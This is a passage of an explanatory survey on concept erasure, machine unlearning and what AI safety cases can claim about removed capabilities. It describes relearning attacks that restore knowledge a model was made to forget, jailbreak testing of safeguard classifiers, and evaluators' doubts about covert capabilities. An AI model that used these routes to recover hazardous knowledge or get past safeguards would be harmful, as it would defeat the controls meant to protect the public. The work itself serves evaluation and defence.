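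LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers, and only the data used to fit the eraser. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. For women and men alike, each number is 1 half the time and −1 the other half, but the two numbers are always equal for women and always opposite for men. Both numbers average zero in each group, so LEACE removes nothing. A nonlinear classifier can still separate the groups by multiplying the two numbers, which gives 1 for every woman and −1 for every man.

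Real representations contain a lot of information of this kind. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four models' representations of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes. They scored each classifier by how often it ranked a random image with the attribute above a random one without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A linear probe trained and tested on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, as the mathematics requires. On new images, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, and small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

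The rest of the network is nonlinear, so after an attribute is erased at one layer, later layers may rebuild it from correlated features. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used an older linear method to remove information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from one of BERT's first seven layers. Probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. Some of the remaining accuracy may have come from information the method missed, since Belrose and colleagues found that it left traces even after 20 rounds.

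Belrose and colleagues instead apply LEACE at every layer in order, passing the altered numbers from each layer to the next. Erasing part-of-speech information this way made language models much worse at predicting text, while removing random directions made little difference, so the models did rely on that information. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under this constraint would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

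### Nonlinear erasure

Researchers have also tried to hide attributes from nonlinear classifiers. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, tested earlier methods with several kinds of nonlinear classifier. Even after the best of those methods was applied, classifiers could still predict the attribute at 8 to 14 points above chance. Their method, Obliviator, repeatedly adjusts the representation to reduce a statistic called HSIC, which with suitable settings is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. It brought the classifiers down to about chance. The method has to estimate HSIC from a limited sample and assumes that any dependence is fairly smooth, so a low value doesn't rule out more intricate dependence.

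*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an encoder network to turn the original representation into a new one. A decoder network is trained to rebuild the original from the new representation and the person's true gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the encoder can drop it without making the reconstruction worse, and a penalty on HSIC encourages this. If the reconstruction is perfect and the new representation is independent of gender, the new representation has lost only the information about gender.

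Using BERT's representations of the biographies, classifiers then identified gender about 56 percent of the time, which is close to chance for this dataset, and profession about 74 percent of the time. With Obliviator, profession accuracy was only 56 to 61 percent at the same level of erasure. In practice, training may not reach the ideal conditions. Using representations from the newer model LLaMA, classifiers still identified gender about 63 percent of the time at the setting that Simai and colleagues highlight.

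Their proof also assumes that gender is independent of everything else worth keeping. They acknowledge that otherwise, fully erasing gender also removes some of the rest, though small departures from independence did little damage in their simulation. *MANCE* (2026) describes the same difficulty with photographs, where it is hard to erase the label "male" while keeping the five attributes most correlated with it, because those attributes are partial proxies for it.

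### What erasure costs

Let X be the original representation, A the attribute and Z the representation after erasure. H measures uncertainty in bits, and I measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Perfect erasure means that I(Z; A) = 0. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that in this case

I(Z; X) ≤ H(X | A)

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. Suppose there are eight equally likely representations, four for each gender. X then contains three bits, one of which is gender, so perfect erasure can keep at most two. An eraser that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least half a bit about gender.

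This loss may be harmless if gender is unrelated to the task, but if the two are related, erasure forces errors. In the earlier bank example, one group repays 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. A lender working from a perfectly erased representation must approve both groups at the same rate, *r*. The share of wrong decisions is then at least the difference between *r* and 0.9 in the first group, and between *r* and 0.7 in the second. The two groups' error rates therefore add up to at least 0.2 for any *r*, even if the original data predicted repayment perfectly.

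*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a bound of this kind, and *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) shows that at least one group must have an error rate of at least half the gap, here 10 percent. The bound measures errors against recorded repayments, so it doesn't show that the lender would be wrong to accept those errors. If past discrimination lowered one group's repayment rate, society may want the lender to bear some of that cost.

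The loss in practice also depends on the method and the model. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that strong erasure often requires removing many dimensions, which can damage other information. Akbari and colleagues erased gender from biographies with much less loss when they used representations from DeepSeek, a more capable model than BERT, and also gave the eraser the profession labels. They take this as a sign that the trade-off reflects what a model has learned, not necessarily a link in the world. Better representations can reduce the loss, but not below the minimum set by a real difference between groups.

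He and colleagues found a further problem in medicine. A hospital might share representations of chest X-rays so that others can build software to detect a collapsed lung. Those representations can also disclose past treatment by revealing whether a patient had a chest tube. In data from a New Zealand hospital, about 88 percent of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of images without a tube.

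A score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise averages 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. One way to make the averages equal is to lower the score of every patient with a tube by 0.77. A patient with a collapsed lung then scores 0.23 with a tube and 1 without, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can work out the treatment from the score. For linear classifiers, He and colleagues prove the general point. When the attribute and the task are associated, a representation that still helps these classifiers with the task can't simultaneously hide the attribute from them overall and among patients with the same diagnosis.

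After LEACE erased information about tubes, a linear classifier's score for detecting collapsed lungs fell from 0.907 to 0.731. An attacker who saw only the representations scored 0.804 at detecting tubes. Knowing only the diagnosis would give a score of 0.886, so an auditor who compared the two scores would have found no leak beyond the diagnosis. Yet an attacker who also knew the diagnosis scored 0.771 at detecting tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. When He and colleagues erased tube information separately within each diagnosis, the score for detecting collapsed lungs recovered to 0.865, but this attacker still scored 0.767.

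The same problem may explain an odd result in the *LEACE* experiments on biographies. Erasing gender cut the gap between men and women in how often a classifier recognised their real profession from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier raised it to 0.158. LEACE hid gender from linear classifiers across the whole dataset, but perhaps not among people in the same profession.

### Which readers an erasure claim covers

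Belrose and colleagues define erasure relative to a set of classifiers. A representation guards an attribute against the set if no classifier in the set can predict the attribute from it better than a constant guess. LEACE guards against linear classifiers. Elazar and Goldberg's training did not guard even against other classifiers of the same design as the adversary, because it had defeated only the adversary trained alongside the network.

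If Z is fully independent of A, no classifier that uses only Z can predict A better than chance, but one that also uses other information might. He and colleagues give an example that amounts to tossing two fair coins and recording only whether they match. The record is independent of the second coin, but anyone who also saw the first coin can work out the second.

Someone who claims to have erased an attribute therefore needs to state which readers the claim covers and what information those readers have. If the reader used in training can't recover the attribute, that is only weak evidence that others can't, because training shaped the representation to defeat that reader. Elazar and Goldberg recommend testing with a separately trained attacker, preferably on new data, and the same advice applies to unlearning dangerous knowledge. He et al. add that the test should include nonlinear attackers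 and compare people with the same task label.

Failed attacks don't rule out that a better one would succeed, and a proof that covers every attack needs assumptions about the data. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can feasibly hide an attribute from all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data was generated, which developers who train on public web text rarely do.

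## What does a safety case claim when it says a capability is gone?

A developer who writes in a safety case that a capability is gone is usually claiming that the model could not cause a certain harm even with every safeguard switched off. The developer's work may support only a much weaker claim. People often use the same words whether the developer skipped some training, filtered out some documents, adjusted the weights or put a filter around the model.

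### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method that several British industries use to show that their systems are safe. The developer describes the system and where it will run, lists the outcomes that would be unacceptable, and argues that each is unlikely enough. For a catastrophe, the limit might be a 0.1 percent chance over the period of use.

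*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* sorts arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download its weights. A control argument is that the system could not cause one given safeguards such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause one but wouldn't. A deference argument relies on assurances from other AI systems that have earned people's trust.

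Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for cyberattacks. They start from a claim that nobody can test directly and replace it, step by step, with claims that somebody can:

1. The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
2. It doesn't enable particular attacks, each defined by an attacker, a method and a target. In their main example, a person with no security training uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
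3. It can't raise that person's performance on a set of *proxy tasks* to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The tasks are exercises in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters.
4. It scored below the apprentice's level when evaluators tested it.

Developers should cover at least the easiest attacks, since a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. Each step rests on an assumption that needs its own support, such as that the exercises resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues list the ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly, or a hostile government might train the model on a private collection of security flaws the evaluators have never seen.

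A proxy task stands in for an attack that nobody can safely try, much as a zip code stands in for race in lending. An evaluator has to worry that the task tracks the attack too poorly, whereas a lender's critics worry that the zip code tracks race too well.

Clymer and colleagues point out that one demonstration is enough to show that a model has a capability, but a failed test may only mean that nobody asked in the right way. They therefore want the model to fail even after evaluators have fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples of people doing the tasks. For a margin of safety, they want it to fail on much easier versions of the tasks too.

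Goemans and colleagues rely on test results and expert judgement, not on what the developer left out of training. A removal claim could help their argument by explaining why the model fails and why it will probably go on failing. Clymer and colleagues classify data filtering and unlearning as control measures. They imagine a developer who erases dangerous facts, keeps checking whether the system has relearned them, and erases them again if so. They rate this as weak to moderate evidence of safety, because many ways of causing harm, such as persuading people to help, don't depend on particular facts. This also works only while the developer keeps hold of the weights. Once the weights are published, the developer can't repeat the erasure, so the removal has to last without it.

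### Four claims that sound alike

| What the developer says | What the statement describes | How the model could still have the capability |
|---|---|---|
| "We didn't train it for this" | The tasks it practised | It carries over skill from other tasks |
| "We filtered the material out" | The documents it learned from | The filter missed some, or other documents imply the same facts |
| "It has unlearned the material" | A change to its weights | The knowledge is still there, or the model can work it out again |
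| "Users can't get at it" | The software around it | Nothing about the model has changed |

Anthropic gave an example of the first row when it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It had tested whether its models could predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Anthropic had not explicitly trained them to do this, and the right answers were unpublished, but its strongest models beat specialised protein models. Shell assembly is the simplest trait of its kind to predict, so the result doesn't show that the models could design a dangerous virus. But anyone who inferred from the lack of explicit training that the models couldn't do the task would have been wrong.

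ITPro quotes Anthropic as having "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, during training, which means trying to keep them down while other capabilities improved. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, summarises the model's published evaluation as showing cyber skill similar to Opus 4.6's, although Opus 4.7 was more capable overall. We would expect this result if the effort worked, but also if the new training had favoured other skills anyway. Only a second version of Opus 4.7, trained without the effort, could separate the two explanations. Anthropic also gave the model safeguards that block high-risk cyber requests, so it didn't rely on the reduction alone.

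A filtering claim is, in principle, the easiest of the four to check. Bogen and colleagues note that a training dataset, unlike a model, can be treated as a database. An auditor can search it for a particular paper. An unlearning claim is harder to check because the word is used for very different methods. Most generative AI methods called unlearning make unwanted answers less likely but don't guarantee that the training material no longer influences the model. The usual evidence is a lower score on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber risks. A model could do badly on those questions and still reason its way to an answer in a longer conversation.

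For the last row, the clearest example is Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5. Separate classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, which Anthropic says happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. In Anthropic's cyber evaluations the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, but nobody was trying to get round them in those tests. In more than 1,000 hours of a public bug bounty, outsiders found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that reliably defeats the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test, and Anthropic thinks that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

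All of this is evidence for a control argument. But Bloomberg Government's headline, *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), described Fable 5 as if Anthropic had removed the skill. The article's opening sentence more accurately says that the model "will be blocked from carrying out cybersecurity tasks". The difference matters because anyone who gets past the classifiers reaches a model that Anthropic described at launch as the world's strongest at cybersecurity.

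The arrangement also includes an inability argument, but it concerns the other model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests that Fable 5 hands over. If that were wrong, the classifiers could catch every dangerous request and still pass it to a model able to help.

### Removal defined by data

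Let D be the training data and F the *forget set*, the part of D that the model should lose. The standard definition of unlearning compares the altered model with one that never saw F:

Unlearn(model, F) ≈ Train(D without F)

The right-hand side is a model trained from scratch on everything except F. The sign ≈ means the two models should be hard to tell apart. Their weights needn't match, because training is partly random, and two runs on the same data in a different order can produce models that answer differently. Retraining from scratch satisfies the definition by construction, so researchers call it the gold standard. It is usually too expensive for a large model, and unlearning methods are attempts to get a similar result for less.

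The definition comes from work on privacy. EU law lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, and engineers wanted to remove one person's influence from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. If the complaint is that the person never agreed to the use of their records, removing that influence may be all the law requires. Bogen and colleagues note that in such a case it may not matter if the model can still infer things about the person from data that other people agreed to share. Some regulators go further, and California's treat certain inferences about a consumer as personal information in their own right.

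A developer worried about weapons has a different problem. Suppose a company's documents include a memo giving the code of its safe, 5481. Another memo says the code is the founder's birth year written backwards, and the company history says the founder was born in 1845. The developer puts the first memo in F and retrains the model on the rest. The new model meets the definition because it is Train(D without F), but anyone can still get the code by asking it to reverse 1845.

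A more thorough removal method would leave the model unable to work out the code. It would meet the standard definition less well, because its model would differ from the retrained one, which can work out the code.

The developer could put the second memo in F as well, and in this example that would be enough. But real capabilities have too many sources for this to work, as CommonCanvas and its Mickey Mouse pictures showed. Bogen and colleagues note that to remove everything that could help an image generator draw Spiderman, a developer would have to take out comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. The formula doesn't specify how to choose F, although that choice determines most of what the model can still do.

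### Removal defined by ability

A safety case can instead define removal by what someone can achieve with the model. Goemans and colleagues' template contains the parts of such a definition (a type of attacker, an amount of effort and a baseline), though it doesn't state them as a formula. They compare how well the attacker does with the model to how well people do with only an internet search.

Let S(M, b) be the chance that a given type of attacker succeeds at a task using model M and a budget b, which could cover hours, money, computing power and access to the weights. Let S₀(b) be the chance of success with the same budget but without M. The capability is gone, up to a budget of B, if

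S(M, b) − S₀(b) ≤ δ for every b up to B

where δ is the largest increase that the developer is prepared to accept. The figures below are invented. They give the chance that a novice finds a serious flaw in a program.

| Budget | Search engine only | Model after unlearning | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 2% | 3% | 30% |
| 400 hours | 10% | 25% | 45% |

If δ is two percentage points, the capability is gone for a novice with 40 hours but not for one with 400. Unlearning did cut the 400-hour novice's chance of success from 45 to 25 percent. A developer who reported only that drop would describe the method accurately but leave out what matters to the victim, that the novice's chance is still 15 points higher with the model than with a search engine.

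The result depends on the baseline. If a rival's free model already gave novices a 25 percent chance of success at 400 hours, a developer who used that model as the baseline could report no increase. That may fairly describe the effect of one more release, but it would let every developer excuse its model by pointing to another developer's.

It also depends on the attacker. Bogen and colleagues imagine someone who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs help only with a step they don't understand. A model that explains one ordinary chemical reaction might greatly improve this person's chances without helping a novice at all. A small increase can also matter if many people try. In the 40-hour row the model adds one percentage point, or about 100 extra successes among 10,000 novices. Goemans and colleagues admit that their template doesn't yet deal properly with attacks that become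 more frequent rather than more skilful.

The main drawback of this definition is that S and S₀ are hard to measure. To estimate them, evaluators need people of the right skill level to attempt the tasks with and without the model, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as a criminal would. Evaluators also can't test every budget, so they have to extrapolate from cheaper tests to make a claim about a well-funded attacker. Even so, only this definition addresses what a safety case is supposed to establish. An inability argument that relied on the standard definition would not cover anything the model could work out.

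### Three ways back

Knowledge that a developer has tried to remove can return by three routes.

*Leftover knowledge* is knowledge that stays in a model's weights after unlearning but no longer shows in its ordinary answers. It is like a race column that a lender's engineers have hidden on screen but left in the file. Bogen and colleagues cite research in which a model that had unlearned facts about biohazards recovered them after further training on unrelated, harmless text. That text is very unlikely to have taught the model those facts, so much of the knowledge was presumably still in the weights.

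*Derivation* means working out the removed knowledge from knowledge that the developer deliberately kept, as with the safe. It corresponds to inferring race from a zip code. It can happen even if the unlearning method worked as intended.

*Reacquisition* means getting the knowledge back from outside, through further training, documents or tools. The lender could do the equivalent by buying a list of its customers' races from a data broker. With a language model, it can be as easy as pasting a document into the prompt, which some researchers call "ununlearning". Reacquisition can also be unintentional. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a system that keeps learning while in use might pick up the missing steps of a weapons project from hundreds of conversations with biology professors.

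The routes can combine, with the user supplying part of the missing information and the model deriving the rest. Suppose a company retrains a model without one patient's records, and a user then types in the patient's address and other personal details. The model may infer the patient's illness from what it learned about similar people.

The standard definition rules out only leftover knowledge. A model that still held the material would differ from one that had never seen it, for instance by relearning it from fewer examples. A model retrained without the material could still derive or reacquire it, so the definition permits both. Under the definition by ability, the capability remains if an attacker can recover it within the budget through leftover knowledge, derivation or reacquisition.

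When evaluators fine-tune a model to test whether it can do a dangerous task, they may be bringing out what it already knows or teaching it something new. The difference matters little to the safety case if an attacker could do the same training with the same resources, but it matters a lot to someone judging the unlearning method. That person could give the same training to a model that never saw the forget set and compare how much each model needs to do the task. If both need about the same amount, the evaluators were probably teaching, and if the unlearned model needs far less, it probably kept some of the knowledge.

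### Inability without removal

A model may also be unable to cause a harm because it isn't capable enough yet, rather than because someone removed a capability. Developers have mostly relied on this kind of argument.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its case about misalignment (the danger that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend) into eight claims. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which roughly means being good at doing harm unnoticed. Most of the others concern the models' motives and the safeguards around them.

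In October, the nonprofit evaluator METR published a review of that case, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. Reviewers working this way can check the company's reasoning, but they largely have to trust its measurements of its models.

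A safety case that argues a model is too weak to be dangerous depends on a limit that nobody chose and that each new model may remove. That limit is also getting harder to measure. Before Mythos 5 came out in June, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on its capabilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but based that judgment partly on the trend from earlier models and on information from Anthropic. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are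 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

Clymer and colleagues expected inability arguments to stop working eventually, because they thought a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous capabilities too. Deliberately removing one capability can let a developer keep making the argument for that capability in a model that is otherwise very strong. But a stronger model is also better at deriving what was removed, so a removal that worked on this year's model might fail on next year's, even if the developer removed exactly the same material.

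## Can a model rebuild what it was made to forget?

A model can usually rebuild what it was made to forget. The unlearning methods tested in 2024 mostly left the knowledge in the weights, where a little further training could bring it back. Methods from 2025 and 2026 resist this much better, at least on small models. It is harder to stop a model from deriving the missing knowledge from other facts it still has, because the developer would also have to remove those facts, which nobody objected to.

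### How unlearning methods work

A developer who wants a model to unlearn something usually trains it a little more, with two aims at once. The training should spoil the model's handling of the forget set but leave it unchanged on a *retain set*, a sample of material that it ought to keep. The training therefore reduces a single total:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The number α sets how strongly the training protects the retain set. Methods differ mainly in L_forget.

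Ordinary training lowers the *loss*, which is high when the model predicts the next word badly. *Gradient ascent* instead raises the loss on the forget set. If the forget set includes the fact that the World Health Organization began in 1948, each step makes the model less likely to answer "1948". Taken too far, gradient ascent also damages the rest of the model. A gentler variant called negative preference optimisation (NPO) lowers the probability of the forgotten text relative to the probability the original model gives it.

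*RMU* (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) instead scrambles the model's internal representations. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) describe it briefly in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. When the model reads a word *t* from the forget set, training reduces ‖h(t) − c·u‖², where h(t) is the representation at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. On the retain set, training keeps the representations close to the original model's. The later layers then receive something like noise whenever the text concerns a forgotten subject.

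In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published an early form of this method and the test that most later work uses. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and the test has about 4,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Publishing questions about truly dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so the experts who wrote the test asked about precursors to that knowledge, components of it or closely related topics.

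The test is therefore itself a proxy, so Li and colleagues checked it against 122 biology questions they had judged too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. This supports using the public questions to measure recall of the more sensitive facts, but a high score doesn't show that a model could combine those facts into the steps needed to make a weapon.

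Unlearning seemed to work well on this test. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, dropped from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on the biology questions, where guessing gives 25 percent. Its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, dropped only from 58.5 to 57.0 percent. Linear probes recovered almost nothing. An automated jailbreak worked on a larger model in fewer than 50 steps before unlearning, but afterward it still failed with 2,500 steps.

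### Retraining on some facts to recover others

When a model recovers an answer after retraining, it may have kept the knowledge through unlearning or learned it from the retraining. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) presents a test to distinguish these two cases.

Researchers collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of events in the twentieth century, and made a model forget all of them. They then retrained it on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). The retraining material neither contained nor implied the answers to the test questions, so the model could not have learned them from it. If the model answered correctly far more often than chance, the answers must have stayed in its weights.

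The safe code from the previous section would be useless in this test, because a model could recover it by derivation.

They also give a strict definition of removal. Let Y be the answer to a question, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The information is gone if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which is the condition for perfect erasure, applied to the weights. If the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning would be no different, apart from the randomness of training.

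None of the three unlearning methods tested on Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, came close to removing the information. The methods were gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Each was set so that the model lost no more than 5 percent of its accuracy on material it was meant to keep. For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio slightly exaggerates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scores 64 percent, then 88 percent of that is 56 percent, which is about four-fifths of the way from guessing to the original score.

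As a check, they retrained a model on invented birthdays of invented people, none of which it had seen before. Its accuracy on the birthdays left out of the retraining reached only 31 percent, so the retraining taught it very little about them. They then taught a model all the birthdays in a short extra round of training and made it forget them. Two of the three unlearning methods now resisted retraining well, with recovery rates below 35 percent. Many unlearning tests use facts taught in this way, so they may make a method look more reliable than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

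The test can reveal leftover knowledge but can't prove that none remains. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test also doesn't work for skills, because nobody can divide a skill like programming into parts where learning one doesn't help with the others. Deeb and Roger had to remove skill-based questions from WMDP before using it. The best available test for leftover knowledge is therefore of little use for checking a claim that a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks has been removed.

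### Recovery after harmless training

An attacker may not need any of the forgotten facts to restore a model's knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, trained unlearned models on general text from public articles about the subjects of some WMDP questions. The text did not answer any question in the test. Another language model graded the answers out of 10. Zephyr-7B averaged 5.9 before unlearning, 1.7 after unlearning with gradient ascent, and 5.2 after training on the harmless text. When NPO was the unlearning method, its score fell to 1.0 and returned to 5.1. RMU, a third method, did better in one respect, since the training restored the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences.

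Hu and colleagues attribute this to correlation. In a small experiment, they had a model memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" and "Mark" appeared side by side, then made it forget the lists. They then retrained it on the same lists, cut off at "Anthony". When the pair had appeared seven times in each list, the model produced "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test. It did so in 97 percent of tests when the pair had appeared five times, in 23 percent when it had appeared three times, and in none when it had appeared once.

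On this reading, harmless text works as a proxy, much as a zip code does. The more closely the text correlates with the forbidden material, the more of that material the model recovers.

An earlier benchmark reported that training a model on text about a forgotten subject restored more than training it on unrelated text. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) attributed much of this difference to the number of training steps rather than the subject of the text, because the benchmark had trained models for more steps on the larger sets of text. When they allowed the same number of steps for each set and compared the best result from each, most of the difference disappeared. For a model that had forgotten Harry Potter trivia, lorem ipsum, the meaningless Latin filler used in page layouts, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

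The researchers then tested whether the subject of the retraining questions or their wording mattered more. They took a model trained on facts about 200 invented authors and made it forget ten of them. They retrained one copy on other questions about those ten authors, such as where each was born. They retrained another copy on questions about different authors, worded like the forgotten questions, such as "What is the full name of the author born in Taipei?" The similarly worded questions brought back the forgotten names far more reliably. When the model had been made to forget with 50 steps of gradient ascent, retraining on questions about the forgotten authors restored nothing, even though the questions named them.

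The names seem to have returned because unlearning had mainly suppressed the words before them. Every forgotten answer began with something like "The full name of the author is", and once retraining restored this phrase, the names came back too. Yoon and colleagues therefore reworded the forget set in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, no names returned. The model also retained more information about the other authors, with a combined score of 0.31 instead of 0.16.

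This weakens the comparison with zip codes, because a zip code carries information about race, while a question about an author from Taipei carries none about the name of an author from Kuwait City. Training on the question undoes the suppression of a name the model still had. Recovery after harmless training is therefore mostly evidence of leftover knowledge, and doesn't show much about whether a model can derive what it lost.

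Correlation probably still plays some part. In the experiment with first names, the wording stayed the same and only the strength of the link between the two names changed. The main experiment by Yoon and colleagues also used short, formulaic facts from a separate round of training, the kind that Deeb and Roger found easier to remove.

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an attack on a model treated with the unlearning method RMU, in which as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the model's hazardous abilities. The researchers who carried out the attack concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as safety training does. If they are right, this kind of unlearning gives a developer no stronger basis than safety training for claiming that a dangerous capability has been removed.

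### Methods that resist retraining

Developers of newer methods have tried to address this criticism. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, repeatedly train a copy of the model to recover the forgotten material, then use that copy to work out which weights to change. They change a weight only if doing so should not harm performance on the retain set. They report a 40 percent improvement over TAR, an earlier robust method. Their largest model had only about a billion weights, and they did not use the test with independent facts.

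Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, did use it. They first looked for the reason that earlier methods fail. A model's representations vary mostly along a few main directions, which many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changes the representations along those directions, and retraining on almost any related text changes them back. In a simplified analysis, the share of the change that retraining reverses along direction *k* is about

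1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · n)

where σₖ² is how much the representations vary in that direction, n is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time retraining has reversed 99 percent of the change along the first, it has reversed less than 5 percent along the second.

Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the main directions before calculating the forget term, so that the changes fall in the minor ones. They combine this with two existing techniques, MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain parts of the network away from their original values, and CIR, which filters each update to avoid the main directions. The table gives the percentage of WMDP biology questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

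| Model | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining on other facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.0 (no unlearning) | not tested | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| The same, with the new method | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

After retraining, the best version scored close to what guessing would achieve and had lost almost none of its general knowledge. It scored 31.6 percent on cybersecurity questions, compared with 57.6 percent for the original model, and 30.9 percent on the dates of historical events, compared with 68.4 percent. Most of the gain in biology came from the older techniques, but the new one made a larger difference in cybersecurity.

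These results show that retraining doesn't always easily reverse unlearning, but they leave open whether the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues describe the minor directions as holding information specific to each example, and argue that retraining on other examples can't reliably reconstruct it. Deeb and Roger expected their test to fail in a similar case, where a method hides each fact separately. Xiao and colleagues also did not test ordinary jailbreaks, which need no retraining.

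A more direct test compares an unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how training updates each weight matrix, and reports that the resulting models recovered less of the forgotten text when retrained on a tenth of it. The version using NPO stayed close throughout to a model trained only on the retained data, which is what the standard definition of unlearning requires. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that a model can resist relearning without becoming harder to train on other tasks. On a three-billion-weight model, its method reduced recovery on WMDP after both harmful and harmless retraining, and made an unrelated task easier to learn.

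### Working a fact out from what remains

The test with independent facts doesn't measure whether a model can derive what it was made to forget, because it leaves out every fact that a model could derive. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured derivation separately. A model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano may still know that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, and it could derive the forgotten fact from these.

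They chose 200 facts for each of two small models to forget. To map what still supported a fact, they started from its subject and asked the unlearned model about possible links to other people, places and things, which they took from a public database. They kept the links that the model confirmed with reasonable confidence and followed them for up to three steps. A stronger model then read the resulting map and rated from 0 to 5 how confidently the forgotten fact could be inferred from it. On a sample of 50 facts, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students.

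Wei and colleagues scored forgetting by how far these ratings fell on average. In most of their tests, counting supporting facts made the score at least 20 percent lower than counting only the fact itself, and in more than half it made the score over 30 percent lower. For one method on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the score dropped from 0.70 to 0.53. Some of the largest percentages mean little because the method had hardly worked even before supporting facts were counted. For example, a drop from 0.037 to slightly below zero counts as more than 100 percent.

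The inferences also vary in strength. One model had apparently forgotten that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It still confirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. The stronger model inferred the forgotten fact from these answers, which was a good guess, but the owner could have hired another architect. The unlearned model might not have made the inference itself. A safety case should still assume a capable questioner, because an attacker can collect facts from one model and reason about them with another.

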